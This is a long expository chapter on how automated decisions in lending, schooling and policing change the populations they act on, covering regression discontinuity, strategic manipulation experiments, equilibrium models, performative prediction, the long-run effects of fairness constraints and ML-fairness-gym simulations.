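A bank with a strict credit score threshold of 700 has no refused applicants at 720 to compare with its borrowers, but it has many refused applicants at 699 and many borrowers at 701. If these two groups are otherwise alike, the difference in their later outcomes is the effect of the bank's decision. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

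Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, used it to evaluate a system that warned schools about pupils at risk of dropping out. The system estimated each pupil's probability of finishing high school on time and added a label of low, moderate or high risk. A pupil got the high-risk label if the estimate plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785. With u for this upper score, t for the cut-off and Y equal to 1 for a pupil who graduates on time, the effect of the label is

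$$\tau = \lim_{u \uparrow t} E[Y \mid u] - \lim_{u \downarrow t} E[Y \mid u]$$

The first term is the graduation rate just below the cut-off, where pupils get the high-risk label, and the second is the rate just above it. Perdomo and colleagues fitted a straight line to the outcomes on each side, using only pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. The method assumes that, without the label, pupils' chances of graduating would change smoothly with the score.

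Among 1,888 pupils near the high-risk cut-off, a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Among 2,746 pupils near the cut-off between low and moderate risk, a moderate label instead of a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). A five-point effect would be valuable, since it is roughly the difference in graduation rate between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The state had scores and outcomes for about 215,000 pupils, but fewer than 1% of them were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to be included in the first estimate.

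The study measures a transition over almost five years, from the start of eighth grade to graduation, and the action is a label rather than a particular kind of help. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no detailed instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. A model could therefore use the estimate for the action "send the school a warning" but not for "give the pupil a tutor".

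If schools had a fixed amount of help to give, part of the estimated effect may also have come from pupils just above the cut-off losing attention to those just below it. Labelling more pupils as high risk would then achieve less than the estimate suggests.

A score alone may also contain too little information to serve as the state. White pupils with a true graduation rate of 80% had scores of around 0.35, while other pupils with the same rate had scores of around 0.6. Pupils with the same score therefore had different chances of graduating depending on their group, and a model that left out the group would average over these differences.

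This design costs a bank nothing extra and requires no experimental loans, but it measures the effect only at the existing threshold. An estimate at 700 is useful for deciding whether to lend at 690, but of little use for applicants at 600. The design also fails if applicants can push themselves over the threshold, as in the earlier example of strategic behaviour, because the people just above it are then those who made an effort to get there.

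### Paying people to change their behaviour

Models of strategic applicants instead need an estimate of how far people change their features when a decision rule rewards the change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, estimated this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Their app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, like the commercial apps that lenders use to decide on small loans. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid people directly for particular behaviour.

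Each week, the app randomly assigned each participant a reward, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, or no reward for changing anything. The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. A person who would normally do something x₀ times a week, and who gets β for each additional time, then does it

$$x^* = x_0 + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

times, where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. In an August 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues put c at about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, with money in US cents. A reward of one cent each would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week from a typical participant, but only about two extra calls. A lender that gave both the same weight in its score would mostly get more texts.

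The researchers then paid people if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. When participants could see the exact rule, the performance of standard rules fell by 23% (standard error 5.9 points), while that of rules that allowed for the estimated costs fell by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). This is better evidence for the strategic models than a simulation would be, because people responded to real rules and were paid according to how they were classified.

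The experiment measures how features change within one week. Sending more texts doesn't raise anyone's income, so the experiment measures gaming, not improvement. It can't show whether people would keep up the behaviour for months, or how they would act with a debt to repay. The participants were volunteers who let researchers monitor their phones, but lenders also deal with other kinds of people. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and then took $30,000 in a day.

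### Modelling without an experiment

Often nobody has run an experiment and the decision has no sharp cut-off. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) recommends writing the model as a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph lets other people see the modeller's assumptions, though it doesn't replace the missing evidence.

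In the example of the loan officer, one arrow runs from work history to the decision and another from work history to later employment. If the bank's files record work history w, the modeller can compare borrowers and refused applicants with the same history, then average over everyone:

$$P(Y \mid do(\text{accept})) = \sum_w P(w)\, P(Y \mid \text{accept}, w)$$

The term do(accept) means that the bank accepts everyone, whatever their history. In that case, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% employment. The matching formula for refusals also gives 75%, so the false effect of 18 points disappears. If the files don't record work history, more data of the same kind won't remove the false effect.

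A modeller can also use a graph to avoid adjusting for too much. Suppose a loan pays for a car repair and the car gets the borrower to work. Comparing only people whose cars run would hide part of the loan's benefit, because the repair is one of the ways the loan helps.

Creager and colleagues describe two uses for such a graph. If the modeller knows the equation behind each arrow, they can simulate a new policy. If not, they can sometimes estimate its effects from data collected under the old one. This estimation requires conditions similar to those for estimates from selective labels, including that no unrecorded variable affects both the decision and the outcome. Data can rarely prove that an arrow is absent, so the modeller should include other plausible graphs in a sensitivity analysis.

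The people affected may know about arrows that the modeller would miss. In system dynamics, a method for modelling feedback, they can help to draw the model as a set of stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which change them. Refused applicants might explain, for example, that they warn their relatives not to apply. If 1,000 people are willing to apply, 60 more become willing each year, and each of 400 refusals puts off an average of 0.2 people, then next year's stock is

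$$1{,}000 + 60 - 400 \times 0.2 = 980$$

Klu, Sethi and colleagues (2023) built *SDGym*, a software library that turns a system dynamics model into an environment for training reinforcement-learning policies. Their demonstration with a model of electric-car adoption shows that the conversion works, but not that people can accurately estimate effects like the 0.2.

The Kenyan study gives some reason to doubt that they can. Björkegren and colleagues also asked people hypothetical questions about changing their phone use. The answers implied that c was only 1.4 times as large for calls as for texts, but the estimate from the experiment was 14 times as large. When the researchers used their fitted model to predict how well an income rule would work once people knew it, the survey-based version still achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the experiment-based version did. For a rule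 that predicted scores on an intelligence test, the survey-based version achieved no improvement. A bank that builds its model with applicants could therefore use their accounts to decide which effects to include, then run a small experiment to measure the ones that matter most.

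## Calculating where the population settles

Once a modeller has measured or assumed values for the transition function, some models are simple enough to solve by hand. In the earlier example with two groups, one year of lending raised group B's qualification rate from 50% to 55%. If the bank keeps accepting the same shares of qualified and unqualified people, the rate will be 58% a year later and will level off at about 65%. That final value is an equilibrium, a state that the loop leaves unchanged.

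### One group under a fixed threshold

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues split next round's qualified people into those who have just become qualified and those who were qualified already. If α is the qualification rate,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = g_0\,(1-\alpha_t) + g_1\,\alpha_t$$

Here g₀ is the average chance that an unqualified person is qualified next round, and g₁ is the average chance that a qualified person still is. Each average covers both the people the bank refuses and the people it accepts. Suppose a loan helps in both cases:

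| Chance of being qualified next round | After a refusal | After a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified now | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Qualified now | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If the threshold accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people, then

$$g_0 = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.14 \qquad g_1 = 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.86$$

At equilibrium, as many people become qualified as stop being qualified, so g₀(1 − α) = (1 − g₁)α. Solving for α gives

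$$\hat\alpha = \frac{g_0}{g_0 + 1 - g_1} = \frac{0.14}{0.28} = 0.50$$

Each round multiplies the distance from 50% by g₁ − g₀ = 0.72. A group that starts at 30% reaches 36% after one round and 46% after five. The final rate is the same wherever the group starts.

Suppose the bank gets worse at recognising good borrowers and accepts only 60% of the qualified people. Then g₁ falls to 0.82 and the group settles at 0.14/0.32, or about 44%. But if we swap the two columns of the table, so that loans do harm, the same drop in acceptance from 80% to 60% raises the level where the group settles from 50% to about 54%. Zhang and colleagues call the helpful case the "leg-up" effect, because an accepted person may get better resources, and the harmful case "lack of motivation", because an accepted person may feel less need to keep up. A modeller who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't tell whether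 a more accurate classifier will leave people better or worse qualified.

Changing the thresholds cannot always equalise two groups' qualification rates. With the original table, the group settles at 25% qualified if the bank refuses everyone and 75% if it lends to everyone. Suppose people in a second group become qualified with probability 0.05 after a refusal and 0.1 after a loan, and stay qualified with probability 0.5 and 0.6. Lending to everyone in that group raises its rate to only 20%, so no pair of thresholds can make the two groups equal. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this, although their formula gives the ratio of unqualified to qualified people and they treat it in the text as the qualification rate. Equalising such groups requires changing the transition probabilities, for example by supporting people after a refusal. If there is only one equilibrium, raising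 any of the four probabilities raises the equilibrium qualification rate.

### When the threshold moves with the rate

A myopic bank lowers its threshold as a group becomes better qualified, because each score then indicates a higher chance of repayment and the bank can profitably accept lower scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the thresholds change continuously with the qualification rates and all the transition chances are strictly between 0 and 1. There may be several equilibria, as an invented example with three score bands shows.

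| Score band | Share of qualified people | Share of unqualified people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 2% |
| Middle | 40% | 8% |
| Low | 10% | 90% |

The bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8. At the qualification rates in this example, it always lends to the high band and never to the low one. The middle band reaches 0.8 only when more than about 44.4% of the group is qualified. With the original transition chances, a group that starts at 45% gets loans in the middle band and rises to 50%, while one that starts at 44% gets no loans in that band and falls to 34%. Both groups respond to loans in the same way, and the bank applies the same rule to both.

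Chance can also move a group from one equilibrium to the other. In a group of 100 people, the qualification rate typically differs from 50% by about five percentage points, so it will soon drop below 44.4% and the group will lose the middle-band loans. In a group of 10,000, the typical deviation is half a point, so such a drop is very unlikely. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) finds that groups can diverge again even after reaching parity. In its model, places are scarce, the highest-ranked candidates get them, and families pass their advantages on.

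When loans do harm, the bank's response pushes the rate back towards the middle instead, but the rate can overshoot and never settle. Suppose the chances of being qualified next round are 0.3 and 0.9 after a refusal, but 0.1 and 0.5 after a loan. Whenever the rate is above 44.4%, the bank lends to the middle band and the rate falls to about 40%. The bank then stops these loans, the rate recovers to about 46%, and the cycle repeats forever. No equilibrium exists here because the bank's threshold jumps between bands. With continuous scores, an equilibrium would exist, but the population might never reach it.

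Zhang and colleagues found such oscillations in a simulation based on the COMPAS records of 5,278 Florida defendants. The "qualification rate" was the share who reoffend, and "acceptance" meant jail. They tried 125 sets of assumed transitions. The rate oscillated in 29% of cases when jail made everyone less likely to reoffend, and in none when jail made everyone more likely to.

They also compared thresholds in the cases that settled. When jail reduced reoffending, jailing more people always lowered the final rate. When jail increased reoffending, jailing fewer people lowered the final rate in 99% of cases. These results mostly follow from the assumptions, so they aren't evidence about whether jail reduces or increases reoffending.

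### What fairness constraints do to the final gap

A bank that must satisfy equal selection rates or equal opportunity usually lowers its threshold for the group it would otherwise accept less often and raises it for the other. Whether this narrows the gap in qualification between the groups depends on how acceptance affects people's later qualification. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' main results, which all assume a single equilibrium.

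| Difference between the groups | Effect of acceptance | Equal opportunity | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their transitions | Helps | Doesn't widen the gap | Doesn't widen the gap |
| Only their transitions | Harms | Doesn't narrow the gap | Doesn't narrow the gap |
| Only the scores of unqualified people, which are lower in one group | Helps | Narrows the gap | Narrows the gap or reverses it |
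| Their scores, but both groups would end up equally qualified without a constraint | Either | Creates a gap | Creates a gap |

The third row also requires accepting a qualified person to be profitable enough compared with the cost of accepting an unqualified one.

The effects can be large. In one of the paper's examples where acceptance harms, the final gap was 18 percentage points without a constraint, 21 with equal opportunity and 28 with equal selection rates. In another, where acceptance helps, the same constraints reduced the gap from 61 points to 49 and 36 respectively. The reversals in the third row occurred in five of the nine listed examples, but the reversed gap never exceeded 0.06 points.

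Groups with different score distributions end up equal only if their transitions happen to compensate for the difference, and Zhang and colleagues say that natural inequality is more common. The last row therefore doesn't mean that fairness constraints usually damage an equal society.

They then applied the model to FICO credit scores, starting with 34% of Black people and 76% of white people qualified. They assumed that loans help: qualified people who got a loan had a 0.9 chance of staying qualified, and unqualified people who were refused had a 0.1 chance of becoming qualified. They varied the other two chances from 0.1 to 0.9. When both groups had the same transition probabilities, equal selection rates generally brought them to the same final qualification rate. Equal opportunity did so only if qualified people had a good chance of staying qualified after a refusal. If that chance was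 low, the gap under equal opportunity grew as loans made more unqualified people qualified. Giving the Black group worse transition probabilities widened the gaps further.

This experiment uses less of the real data than it seems to. If there is only one equilibrium and the population reaches it, the starting rates, including their original 42-point gap, don't affect the final gap. Zhang and colleagues chose the transitions themselves, and they acknowledge that transitions can be extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can reverse the conclusion.

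### Retraining until the model stops changing

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the bank always knows how scores relate to qualification. A bank that doesn't know this has to refit its classifier to recent data, which its previous classifier helped to produce. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analysed this process in the 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*.

Suppose a lender predicts that a share p of its borrowers will repay. The lender charges more interest when p is low, and the higher payments cause more defaults. Let the true repayment rate be 0.3 + 0.4p. If the lender starts by predicting 90%, 66% repay. It retrains and predicts 66%, and 56% repay. The next rate is 53%, and the rate converges to 50% with further retraining. At that point the prediction is correct and retraining changes nothing.

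The 2020 paper calls such a model stable. If θ stands for the model, ℓ for its loss on an example z, and 𝒟(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying it, then a stable model satisfies

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

whereas an optimal model satisfies

$$\theta_O = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

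A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces when deployed, whereas an optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

In the example, the stable and optimal predictions are both 50% under squared error, but this is a coincidence. If the true repayment rate is 0.25 + 0.4p, the stable prediction is about 42%, but the optimal one is 25%, at which 35% of borrowers repay. The lender's optimal prediction is ten points too low, yet its average squared error is slightly smaller than at the stable point (0.238 instead of 0.243). This is because a pessimistic prediction causes more defaults, and outcomes are easier to predict when most of them are the same. "Optimal" here refers only to the loss, and borrowers are better off at the stable point.

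Retraining is certain to converge when people react weakly enough. The theorem has three ingredients:

- the sensitivity ε, which limits how far the distribution moves when the model's parameters change by one unit;
- the smoothness β, which limits how fast the slope of the loss changes;
- the strong convexity γ, which is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges if

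$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

For squared error, β and γ are equal, and in the example ε is 0.4, so the lender removes 60% of the remaining distance each time it retrains.

The sensitivity condition is hard to satisfy when an organisation acts on a threshold. Suppose a school tutors a class only if a model predicts a pass rate below 50%, and every student passes with tutoring and none without it. If the model predicts 100%, the school doesn't tutor the class and nobody passes. The retrained model predicts 0%, so the school tutors the class and everyone passes. Retraining alternates between the two predictions forever, and no stable model exists. The 2020 paper uses the same example without the school. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption that a model's effects are weak and smooth "patently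 false in practice", and cite medicine and education as fields where people act on thresholds.

Even without a jump, strong reactions can make a stable model hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The difficulty comes from models with many parameters, so a lender with a single prediction can still plot the true rate against p and see where the two are equal. Adding a penalty for large parameters increases γ and can restore convergence, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may also remove the equilibria that mattered.

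Farina and Perdomo avoid these problems by letting an organisation choose at random among several models. They call the mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data. The school could predict 49% for half its classes and 50% for the rest. Half the classes then get tutoring, half the pupils pass, and no single prediction would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the pooled data.

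Such a mixture always exists if the loss is convex, however people react. To find one, an organisation needs roughly d log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε now stands for the tolerated excess loss. For 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 90 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A platform that updates its model every week could do this in under two years, but a bank that deploys one model a year would need about 90 years.

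The school example also shows why stability is a poor goal by itself. If the school predicted 49% for every class, every pupil would get tutoring and pass. Twice as many pupils would pass, and the squared error would rise only slightly, from about 0.255 to 0.26. But a developer who retrained on the results would see 100% passing and raise the prediction, which would end the tutoring.

### When the population remembers earlier models

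In the 2020 theory, the same model always produces the same distribution. Brown and colleagues let the distribution depend on the previous distribution as well as the model. The equilibrium is then a distribution paired with a classifier that leaves it unchanged and performs best on it.

Memory makes convergence harder because last round's data affects people both directly and through the retrained model. Suppose this year's repayment rate is 0.1 + 0.4y + 0.4p, where y is last year's rate and p is the rate the lender predicts. A lender that retrains sets p equal to y, so the next rate is 0.1 + 0.8y. This also converges to 50%, but each retraining closes only 20% of the remaining gap.

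If both effects are 0.6 and the formula is −0.1 + 0.6y + 0.6p, a lender at 55% moves to 56%, then 57%, and continues away from 50%. Without memory, an effect of 0.6 would have converged. Brown and colleagues' condition is accordingly stricter:

$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1$$

For squared error, ε must be below one half instead of below one.

They define the optimal classifier as the one with the lowest long-run loss if the organisation keeps it forever. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this in reinforcement learning terms as repeating a single action. A lender that could change its classifier over time might do better, for example by lending generously at first and tightening later. With memory, the upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal classifiers grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ε), so it doubles when ε is one half.

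Groups that are treated equally at equilibrium can still be treated unfairly before they reach it. In a credit simulation, Brown and colleagues let three groups with identical starting data react to the lender's classifier at different speeds. All three ended with the same rate of favourable predictions. Over the first ten rounds, though, the fastest group received 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the lender retrained every round, and 2.1% more when it waited for all the groups to catch up. The later equality would not help an applicant who needed a loan during those rounds.

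### Can a fairer policy cost the bank less?

A myopic bank treats every loan below its break-even point as a loss. In Valdrighi and colleagues' paper on delayed costs, whether a fairer policy later saves the bank money depends mainly on what happens to someone exactly at that point.

In the running example, lending to an applicant who repays with probability 0.8 earns nothing on average. Suppose repaying raises that probability to 0.9, while a default lowers it so far that the bank refuses the person next time. The next loan to a successful borrower earns £500. Lending now therefore brings in 0.8 × £500 = £400 next year, and refusing brings in nothing. In general, the gain at the break-even point is

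$$c_{FP}\,(\alpha^+ - \bar c) = 4{,}000 \times (0.9 - 0.8) = £400$$

where c_FP is the cost of a default, α⁺ the repayment probability after one repaid loan, and c̄ the break-even probability. A bank that counts only the loans it makes therefore gains next year from lowering its threshold at least slightly, whenever repayment makes borrowers more reliable.

The paper's comparison counts only the costs after the population has changed, which makes generous policies look cheaper than they are. For example, lending to an applicant whose repayment probability is 0.72, and rises to 0.82 after a repaid loan, adds £72 to next year's expected profit but loses £400 this year. A bank that added up both years would lower its threshold by less. It would still lower the threshold somewhat, because applicants just below 0.8 cost it almost nothing in the first year.

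In the FICO simulation, a default cost the bank five times what a repaid loan earned. A default lowered a score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. The researchers measured unfairness as the refusal rate of the worse-off group and varied the reward for repaying.

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that a higher weight beats | Black applicants' threshold at the first unbeaten weight |
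|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

The bank's own preferred threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The white threshold stayed the same in all three cases.

The result changed when unfairness was defined as the gap between the two groups' refusal rates. The bank could also reduce this gap by refusing more white applicants, and it raised the threshold for them from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. White applicants made up 88% of the population, so the lost business outweighed the gains from Black applicants. The bank's later costs were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. The argument that fairness pays for itself is therefore much stronger for policies that extend lending than for those that only equalise it between groups.

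It also matters how the bank measures its loss. Suppose a bank cares only about accuracy, and an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying. Whether it lends or refuses, it will be wrong half the time. If it lends and the applicant defaults, suppose their chance of repaying drops to 20%, while repaying leaves it at 50%. The bank can then refuse the defaulter and be wrong only 20% of the time. Its average error next year falls from 50% to

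$$0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 35\%$$

and the average chance of repaying falls from 50% to 35% as well. The bank has become more accurate by making people worse borrowers.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with scores that could fall after a default but never rise. As the fairness weight increased from zero, the bank lent to more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their average qualification fell. The accuracy-based loss still improved, but a loss based only on the loans the bank made never improved.

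### The cost of fairness over many rounds

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, extend the question from one change in scores to a long sequence. Their fairness rule limits the difference between the groups' average scores after the bank has acted. The price of fairness is the share of profit that the bank gives up to satisfy this rule, in the worst case:

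$$\text{PoF} = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{best profit under the rule}}{\text{best profit without it}}\right)$$

Over a single round, the rule can cost the bank close to 100% of its profit. Suppose everyone in group A is certain to repay and would gain 10 points from a loan. Everyone in group B repays with probability two thirds, so lending to them leaves their average score unchanged. If A starts one point ahead and the rule allows a gap of two points, the bank can lend to only a tenth of A, because lending to B doesn't narrow the gap. The bank loses 90% of its profit by refusing loans to reliable borrowers.

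This is an extreme case, since people one point apart rarely have such different chances of repaying. Jabbari and Wang also prove that the price can be high when the groups' score distributions are almost identical, but that result requires an even stricter rule. If the groups differ in only 1% of their members and scores run from 0 to 100, their average scores can differ by at most one point, so a rule that allows a two-point difference would cost the bank nothing.

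For lending over many rounds, they propose an investment policy that lends to people whose scores should rise on average, even if the first loans lose money. Scores drift upwards until most of these borrowers reach the maximum, where the bank earns the most from each loan. The early losses become a small part of the total, and the price of fairness approaches zero or a small value. The rule must still allow for the gap caused by people to whom the bank never lends.

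The proofs need strong assumptions. In one version, a borrower's default probability must start very low and fall by at least two thirds after each repaid loan. With the running example's costs, unprofitable borrowers have at least a 20% chance of defaulting, which is too high for the theorem to apply. It therefore covers only borrowers who were already profitable and gives little guidance on investing in the others.

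A second version drops these assumptions but requires the bank to lend to each person many times before their score changes. The number of loans per person in each round is 5(C⁺ − C⁻) log T, where C⁺ and C⁻ are the score changes after a success and a failure, and T is the number of rounds. With changes of +10 and −20 points and 100 rounds, this is about 690 loans. That might be practical for an advertising platform testing small offers, but not for a lender.

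Jabbari and Wang's simulation is more informative because it doesn't rely on these conditions. They followed a million artificial people for 100 rounds, with repayment probabilities that rose steadily with the score. The investment policy reduced the gap between the groups and earned more in total than a myopic policy and two policies that restricted the gap in every round. None of these alternatives maximised long-run profit, so the comparison shows that a policy that plans ahead can outperform short-sighted ones, but it doesn't measure the price of fairness as the paper defines it.

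The result also depends on the assumption that scores never fall unless a borrower defaults. In Zhang and colleagues' model, qualified people can become unqualified even after a successful loan, perhaps because they lose a job. The bank then has to keep investing to hold the population at equilibrium, so its costs continue past the first few rounds.

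## Simulating many rounds and measuring the result

A modeller can solve the models in the last section by hand because one or two numbers describe each group. This is usually not possible when the classifier uses ten features. If the bank also refits the classifier every year, next year's policy depends on who happened to apply, whom the bank accepted and which borrowers defaulted. The modeller can instead simulate the process by creating artificial applicants and following them through many rounds of decisions.

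A simulation also needs much less storage than a full description of the population. The earlier example with ten features had about 39 million population shares, while a program that follows 10,000 people stores 10,000 records. However, each run produces only one of many possible histories.

### Running the simulation

```
for each random seed:
    create the starting population
    for each policy:
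        start from a copy of that population
        for each round:
            choose who applies
            accept or refuse each applicant
            draw whether each applicant would repay
            update scores, qualifications and willingness to apply
            save repayments for accepted applicants only
            if retraining is due, refit the classifier to the saved records
        calculate the measures from the full history
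compare the policies seed by seed
```

The program draws an outcome for every applicant, but the bank's training records contain only the borrowers, as a real bank's would. The modeller uses the hidden outcomes only at the end, to calculate measures such as true positive rates.

A case with a known answer is a useful first test of the program. In the earlier example of one group under a fixed threshold, the qualified share should rise from 30% to 36% after one round. With 1,000 simulated people, the result should usually be within about two percentage points of 36%, so 42% would almost certainly mean a mistake in the code.

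A random seed is a number that fixes the program's sequence of random draws. Using the same seeds for both policies makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a bank's total profit varies between runs with a standard deviation of £100,000 under either policy. If the runs are independent, the difference in profit has a standard deviation of £141,000. If shared seeds give the two profits a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to £45,000, and the modeller needs a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

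A paired comparison of two policies works only if each person gets the same random draws under both. If the program draws repayments only for accepted applicants, a policy that accepts more people uses more random numbers, so later applicants get different draws. Drawing a repayment outcome for every applicant, accepted or not, avoids the problem.

The number of runs also limits which events the modeller will see. If a group collapses in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five runs will include no collapse, and a 4% chance that 30 runs will include none. Averages can also hide differences between runs. In the earlier example with two equilibria, a group could settle at 50% or 34% qualified. If half the runs end at each level, the average is 42%, although no run ends there. A plot of the individual runs would show the split.

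### ML-fairness-gym and its three studies

Google's ML-fairness-gym provides ready-made parts for such simulations. An environment contains the population and the rules for how it changes, an agent makes the decisions, and a metric computes a measurement from the run's history. The design follows OpenAI's Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement-learning problems.

Unlike the agent, metrics have access to the full state. A metric can therefore check whether a refused applicant would have repaid, as ML-fairness-gym's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains. A metric can also go to any point in a run and test what would have happened after a different action. The developers recommend using several metrics and publishing the settings and random seeds with the results. They decided against leaderboards because different ideas of fairness are often hard to compare.

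D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues used the software for three studies in *Fairness is not Static* (2020). The lending study extends Liu and colleagues' one-step model to many rounds. Two groups start with different credit scores, and borrowers may apply again. One bank sets its thresholds to maximise short-term profit, while the other does the same but must satisfy equal opportunity at every step.

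The equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximising bank did. Srinivasan reports that this group received significantly more loans as a result, but that its credit scores also fell further behind the other group's. Which bank someone prefers would therefore depend on whether they judge the policy by access to credit or by credit scores.

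Suppose the equal-opportunity bank makes 300 extra loans to the disadvantaged group and borrowers repay 40% of them. The group then has 120 more repayments and 180 more defaults. We can't tell from these numbers whether the borrowers are better off, because they leave out what people did with the money. In Karlan and Zinman's experiment, loans seemed to help people keep their jobs, an effect that wouldn't show up in the number of loans or the credit score. A modeller who cares about employment has to include it in the state.

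The wider credit gap may also depend on how much the bank and the borrower lose from a default. In the software's lending demonstration, a default costs the bank as much as a repaid loan earns, so the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of one half. If a default also lowers a score by as much as a repayment raises it, the borrower breaks even at one half too. Any applicant accepted only because of the fairness constraint then loses points on average. In the running example, by contrast, applicants with repayment probabilities between two thirds and 0.8 gain points on average from loans that lose the bank money, so a simulation with those numbers could show the constraint narrowing the gap.

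The demonstration also gives the bank unusually good data to start with. The bank lends to everyone for the first 200 steps, then uses those loans to find the most accurate threshold, so selective labels don't affect its first threshold.

#### Attention allocation

In the second study, an agent has a limited number of units of attention, such as inspectors or patrols, to divide between several sites where harmful incidents happen. The environment builds on the policing urn described earlier and on later work about fair allocation. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a harder version with 30 units and five sites. The number of incidents at a site, y, is random with mean μ. If the site gets a units, the agent discovers

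$$\hat y = \min(a, y)$$

incidents. A site with three units can therefore record at most three incidents, even if ten happen. An analyst who treats the recorded number as the true one will underestimate incidents most at the busy sites that get little attention.

Attention also prevents incidents. Each unit lowers a site's mean for the next round by a fixed amount, and the mean rises at a site that gets no attention. Suppose both changes are 0.1 for every site. Giving all 30 units to one site lowers its mean by 3 and raises the other four by 0.1 each, so the total falls by 2.6. Giving each site six units lowers the total by 3. If the first site's mean was only 2, 10 of the 30 units given to it are wasted, because the mean can't fall below zero.

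Xu and colleagues subtract a point from the agent's score for every missed incident. Counting discoveries would be a poor measure in this environment, because preventing incidents leaves fewer to discover. Their fairness measure compares the share of incidents that the agent discovers at each site over the whole run. Spreading attention works better partly because, under the simulation's rules, even one unit of attention stops a site from getting worse. A modeller would need evidence for that rule before using the result to plan real patrols.

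#### College admissions

In the third study, which extends two 2019 analyses of strategic manipulation, applicants can pay to raise their scores and a college decides whom to admit. An invented example shows what repeated rounds can add to the analysis.

Suppose two groups of equal size have scores spread evenly around 70, and only people with an original score of at least 70 succeed at the college. A place is worth 12 units to everyone. Raising a score by a point costs one unit in group A and three in group B, so a place is worth a gain of up to 12 points to people in A and up to four to people in B. The college starts with a threshold of 70 and raises it by a point each year as long as fewer than half the students admitted at exactly the threshold succeed.

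The admission threshold stops at 74. Applicants from A now get in if their original score was at least 62, while those from B need at least 70. The true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so the college satisfies equal opportunity. But with an original score of 70, an applicant from A spends 4 units to get in and an applicant from B spends 12, which is the entire value of the place. The simulation has to record what applicants spend, because otherwise its measures will leave out most of the difference between the groups.

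All of these environments are deliberately simple. The documentation page *Environments* warns that good performance in one of them is not enough to certify a system for real use. The developers recommend using the simulations to identify patterns that researchers can look for in real data and field tests.

### Adding up fairness over time

The lending study also found that satisfying equal opportunity at every step doesn't satisfy it over the whole run. In the following example, the bank accepts the same share of qualified applicants from each group every year.

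| | Qualified applicants accepted in group A | Qualified applicants accepted in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Year two | 90 of 100 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Both years | 140 of 200 (70%) | 68 of 120 (57%) |

The two-year rates differ because most of B's qualified applicants applied in the year when the bank was strict. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups of data changes or reverses a comparison.

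Whether the 13-point gap is unfair depends on why B had only 20 qualified applicants in the second year. If the bank's refusals in year one left people poorer or discouraged them from applying, the gap reflects harm that the yearly rates leave out. If many people in B needed their loans a year earlier, the gap comes from when people applied, and the bank treated everyone who applied at the same time alike. Rerunning the simulation on the same population with the effect of refusals switched off can distinguish these explanations.

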